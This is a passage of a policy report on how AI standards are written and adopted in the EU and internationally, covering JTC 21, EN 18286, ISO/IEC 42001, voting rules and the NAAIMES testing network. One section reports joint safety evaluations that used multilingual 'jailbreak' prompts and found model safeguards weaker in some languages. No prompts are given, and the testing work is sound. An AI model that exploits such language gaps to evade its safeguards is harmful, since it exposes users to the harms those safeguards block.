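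The request could widen debate. If JTC 21 published its minutes and members' affiliations, outsiders could see who proposed a measure of bias and which alternatives the committee dropped. They could then challenge the choice in the public enquiry instead of commenting only on the wording. But the Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act, and the Commission says that the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC are their own affair. The request also came too late for EN 18286. By the Commission's own reasoning, the public gained the right to see that text when it was cited in October, months after the vote.

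### The proposal to reform standard-setting

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four.

Only part of that time goes on debate. CEN and CENELEC's *CEN CENELEC follow up to IMCO structured dialogue with EVP Séjourné* gives the 2024 average as 6.1 years from the Commission's request to citation. Of this, 1.2 years passed after publication, including 0.9 years for the Commission's citation process. The Commission has since cut its part to 0.7 years, so some time can be saved without shortening discussion. However, a four-year average would not have kept the AI Act on schedule, because EN 18286 took less time than that and was still late.

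Several of the proposed measures are mainly meant to speed up standard-setting. The Commission would set clearer deadlines, and companies could use interim outputs to help show that they comply. If those outputs included an unfinished bias standard, one measure of fairness might become normal practice while people were still arguing about it.

Other standards organisations could also contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, expects the proposal to benefit open-source communities. Their entry would bring new people into the process. An industry consortium with a few large members would speed up the work but do little to widen participation, so how much participation widens depends largely on the conditions for admission.

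The proposal would also clarify common specifications, the technical requirements that the European Commission writes itself when suitable standards are missing. The AI Act already allows them, but in February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use them and said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Common specifications would move decisions on questions like fairness from a private committee to an institution that answers to the European Parliament. This would meet part of BEUC's objection about authority, but it might not involve more people, particularly if a late standard forced officials to write the text quickly. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, warns that extending the use of these specifications before the wider reform could cause fragmentation and uncertainty, and that copyright questions remain open.

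The proposal does more for debate where it strengthens the duty of standards bodies to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and where it adds transparency requirements. Free online access to harmonised standards would help people check the rules that affect them, although it mostly puts into legislation what the Court has already decided.

The European Parliament and the Council must still examine the proposal. On 3 December, SBS and two other business groups published the *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which welcomes the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation of small firms. SBS already chairs the working group that drafted EN 18286, but it still thinks small firms have too little say in the system.

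## Do global standards bodies create one zone for AI or several?

JTC 21 is one of many committees that write AI standards. In 2025 several global organisations launched a joint catalogue of their work, which covers more than 700 AI standards and technical reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*. Whether so many documents could form one technological zone depends partly on who writes them and whether anybody has to follow them.

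### Who votes on AI standards

SC 42 is the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. Its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), lists basic concepts, data, trustworthiness and uses of AI among SC 42's subjects. SC 42 also advises other ISO and IEC committees that deal with AI. Its secretariat is American, and it first met in Beijing in 2018.

Experts, many of them employees of technology companies, write SC 42's drafts, but national standards bodies vote on them, with one vote per country. According to JSA, the Japanese Standards Association, ISO confirmed in 2026 that this rule holds even when several committees share a project. A country that sits on two of the committees still gets one vote, and it must agree on a single national position before voting. The EU's member states therefore have up to 27 votes, while the United States and China have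 one each, although nothing obliges the 27 to vote together. CEN and CENELEC, by contrast, give larger countries' votes more weight.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are states. Companies and universities can pay to join its technical work, but only governments approve standards with regulatory implications. IEEE, an engineers' association based in the United States, lets individuals or companies vote directly, whatever their nationality. A draft passes if 75% of the ballot group vote and 75% of those voting approve. IEEE has published a standard on algorithmic bias this way. A large technology company can therefore work through a national delegation in SC 42, as a paying member in the ITU and under its own name in IEEE, but few small companies could afford to do all three.

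### What gives a standard effect

None of these organisations can force anybody to follow its standards. A standard takes effect when somebody with power over a company relies on it. A bank, for example, may refuse to buy recruitment software unless the supplier is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Independent auditors, not ISO, issue the certificates, and SC 42 has also written requirements for the auditors. iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a catalogue of the committee's publications, describes these requirements as supporting competence, consistency and reliability. A government can also adopt an international standard as a national one or refer to it in a law.

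Trade law adds some pressure towards common standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Peru used this rule to win a case against the EU in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, although an international food standard allowed sellers to use the name for related fish if they added a qualifier.

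A similar complaint about AI would be harder to win. The EU could argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is an ineffective way to protect fundamental rights, since it lets companies choose many of their own controls. The agreement covers only goods, and CV-sorting software may not count as one when employers use it as an online service. Trade law gives the EU a reason to start from international standards, but probably does not prevent it from adding to them.

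### How international texts become European standards

CEN has cooperated with ISO under the Vienna Agreement since 1991, and CENELEC has a similar arrangement with IEC, the Frankfurt Agreement. According to the European Commission, CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international text, with or without changes, or write a "homegrown" standard. The choice affects who runs the work. A body from outside Europe may hold the secretariat of an international committee, while CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* names the Danish standards body as the secretariat of JTC 21.

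In 2024 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre pointed out that writing a standard from scratch can take a long time and that Europe could use ISO and IEC work for the AI Act. According to The European Files, a policy magazine, JTC 21 adopts SC 42's standards where it considers them relevant, to keep European and international standards as close as possible.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an example of the first route. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) confirms that the European version has no technical differences from the 2023 original. DIN (2026), the German standards body, lists a German committee, a JTC 21 working group and an SC 42 working group as responsible for the same text. China has also adopted it as national standard GB/T 45081-2024.

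But adopting a text does not give it a role in EU law. The catalogue of EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, lists the directives or regulations that each standard supports, and for ISO/IEC 42001 it lists "None". According to Adam Leon Smith, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act, so JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead.

JTC 21 has chosen a middle course for logging, the automatic recording of what an AI system does. SC 42 is writing the technical standard, ISO/IEC 24970, while JTC 21 writes a second document that refers to the international work and links it to the Act (Smith 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). Neither was finished in June 2026. Smith presents this as a deliberate division of labour, with technical content at the international level and legal content at the European one. That suits logging, since engineers in Seoul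 and Munich can record the same event in the same way. It suits quality management less well, because the two standards there set different goals for the company.

### A certified company enters the EU market

Suppose a Canadian company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which a bank at home required, and now wants to sell its CV-sorting software in the EU. CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286 expressly covers providers outside the EU that intend to enter its market, as well as those already in it.

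Much of the company's paperwork carries over. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, rate the overlap between ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 as high for management responsibility, planning, support, document control and internal review. The main difference is that ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation governs its AI, whereas EN 18286 covers whether each of a defined set of AI systems complies with the Act, from design to retirement.

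| Subject | Under ISO/IEC 42001 | Further work for the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership, training and records | In place | Define which AI systems the arrangements cover |
| Data management | The company selects its controls | Set procedures that it cannot opt out of |
| Design and testing | Requirements for the general process | Specify and test each AI system |
| Monitoring | The organisation's performance | The CV sorter's performance after sale |
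| Serious incidents | No reporting procedure | Set up reporting to the authorities |
| Proof | Certificate from an outside auditor | Self-assessment, EU declaration and CE marking |

The last row is odd because the Canadian company has paid an outside auditor for a certificate that the AI Act does not require, yet must still carry out an assessment that no outsider will check in advance. It must also appoint a representative in the EU. Meeting EN 18286 would not be enough either, because the software must separately meet the Act's requirements on bias, accuracy and human oversight.

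Naderi and colleagues work for BSI, which sells certification and testing. They state on one slide that any provider of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment, which is wrong for recruitment software. Their comparison of the clauses is more reliable because anyone who buys the two standards can check it. EN 18286 is voluntary, so the company could also keep its existing system, add the missing procedures and explain the result to an inspector.

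Moving in the other direction is harder. Naderi and colleagues considered whether companies whose AI is not high-risk could use EN 18286, and found that an auditor could assess about 47% of its clauses as written. Another 37% would need reinterpretation, and 16% would serve no purpose without the Act's legal duties. A company that sold only in Canada would be in a similar position. The international certificate can therefore be used more widely than the European standard, partly because it has less demanding requirements.

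### Shared testing as a metrological zone

A management certificate does not show how well the software sorts CVs. For test results to be accepted across borders too, testers in different countries would have to get the same figure for the same system, creating what Barry calls a metrological zone.

The most likely builders of such a zone are the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and Britain became coordinator. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada,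 the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of the roles each institute played, found none after the third. American, British and Singaporean testers ran the first as a pilot in November 2024. The network tested a model on two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot, and members compared their notes to see how differences in method had affected the results.

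Singapore's institute led the second exercise, in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) gives the full account. The teams tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Another AI model and human reviewers each assessed the answers.

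The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the pattern varied with the type of harm. The AI grader was also not equally reliable in every language. The teams concluded that they needed translations adapted to local culture, better-tested instructions for the AI grader and clearer guidelines for the human reviewers.

This resembles the laboratory effects in the bathing-water case, but is harder to correct. Water laboratories could test matched samples, whereas a Telugu translation of a prompt about fraud never exactly matches the English original. A poor score may therefore come from the model, the translation or the grader. The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) includes separate analyses of variations in the prompts and of bugs in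 the virtual machines used for testing, either of which could change a score while the model stayed the same.

In July 2026 the network completed its first common guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). Under this guidance, evaluators should always score answers by the same criteria, but they may vary the prompts and settings to find the most a model can do. Two institutes could therefore both follow the guidance and publish different figures for the same model. In the guidance's hiring example, a business may want a test that penalises missing strong candidates, or one that penalises letting weak candidates through. Two buyers of the same CV sorter could reasonably choose different tests.

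The NAAIMES guidance also leaves out how to interpret results, how to test safeguards and most of the specifics of testing agents, although the network plans further work on agents. So far the institutes have made their procedures more alike without creating a common unit of measurement. The guidance isn't binding, but it has a link to EU law because it cites the requirement in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models that evaluations be valid and reproducible. Providers that follow the code will need methods of this kind, and the network's are an obvious choice.

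### American, Chinese and European policy

The American government treats standards partly as an area of competition. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommends using the country's position in standards bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence. NIST (2026) announced in February that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American member of the testing network, would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there. It also said that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. The July guidance supports this, because it openly builds on a NIST document. Although the United States has shaped the network's method, it has done less of the joint testing. It took no part in the third exercise, and the report on the second does not name it among the participants.

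China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, also from July 2025, is more cooperative in tone and supports work through ISO, IEC and the ITU. At home, China makes some standards compulsory. One of them, GB 45438-2025, has prescribed since September 2025 how online services must label AI-generated content. A company in China, unlike the Canadian company in the EU, cannot devise its own method and defend it to an inspector.

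The EU starts from its own law and uses international standards where they fit. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says European experts also contribute to ISO, IEC and ITU work, so they can help shape texts before JTC 21 decides whether to adopt them. But Adach counts the use of international standards in EU regulation among the difficulties behind the October 2026 reform proposal. The EU has also renewed its push for a global AI pact and is pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

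### A common core or rival blocs?

The Seoul Statement, which ISO, IEC and the ITU issued in December 2025, is weak evidence of convergence, since the three organisations promised a way of working and no country promised to accept the resulting standards. ISO expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries at the meeting (*International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit*, 2025). According to techUK, a British industry association, the organisations' commitments include reflecting in their standards how people develop and experience AI in practice.

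The history of ISO/IEC 42001 is much better evidence. Europe and China have both adopted the text, and a company certified in Canada can reuse much of its work to prepare for the AI Act. The logging standards show the same thing in a narrower field. If JTC 21's remaining standards also refer to SC 42's methods, engineers in many countries will share much technical practice even where their laws differ.

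Standards bodies do not divide neatly into rival blocs, whose members would follow common rules and keep others at a distance. American, Chinese and European delegates work in the same subcommittee. Britain and Switzerland have to adopt the EU's quality standard, EN 18286, although neither applies the AI Act. The EU also belongs to the testing network, whose guidance draws on an American document. The evidence for blocs comes mainly from policy. The United States describes standards as a contest, China is outside the testing network, and the EU wrote EN 18286 when the international quality standard did not suit its law.

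The evidence fits a common core better than rival blocs, but the core is thin, consisting mostly of management methods, vocabulary and some technical procedures. Countries differ much more over what a system must achieve, who checks it and what happens if it fails, and agreement in SC 42 has had little effect on those questions. The Canadian company can therefore use one management system but faces a separate set of tests, documents and legal duties in each market. A large competitor can spread the cost of meeting these requirements over many customers, while a small one may decide to sell only at home.
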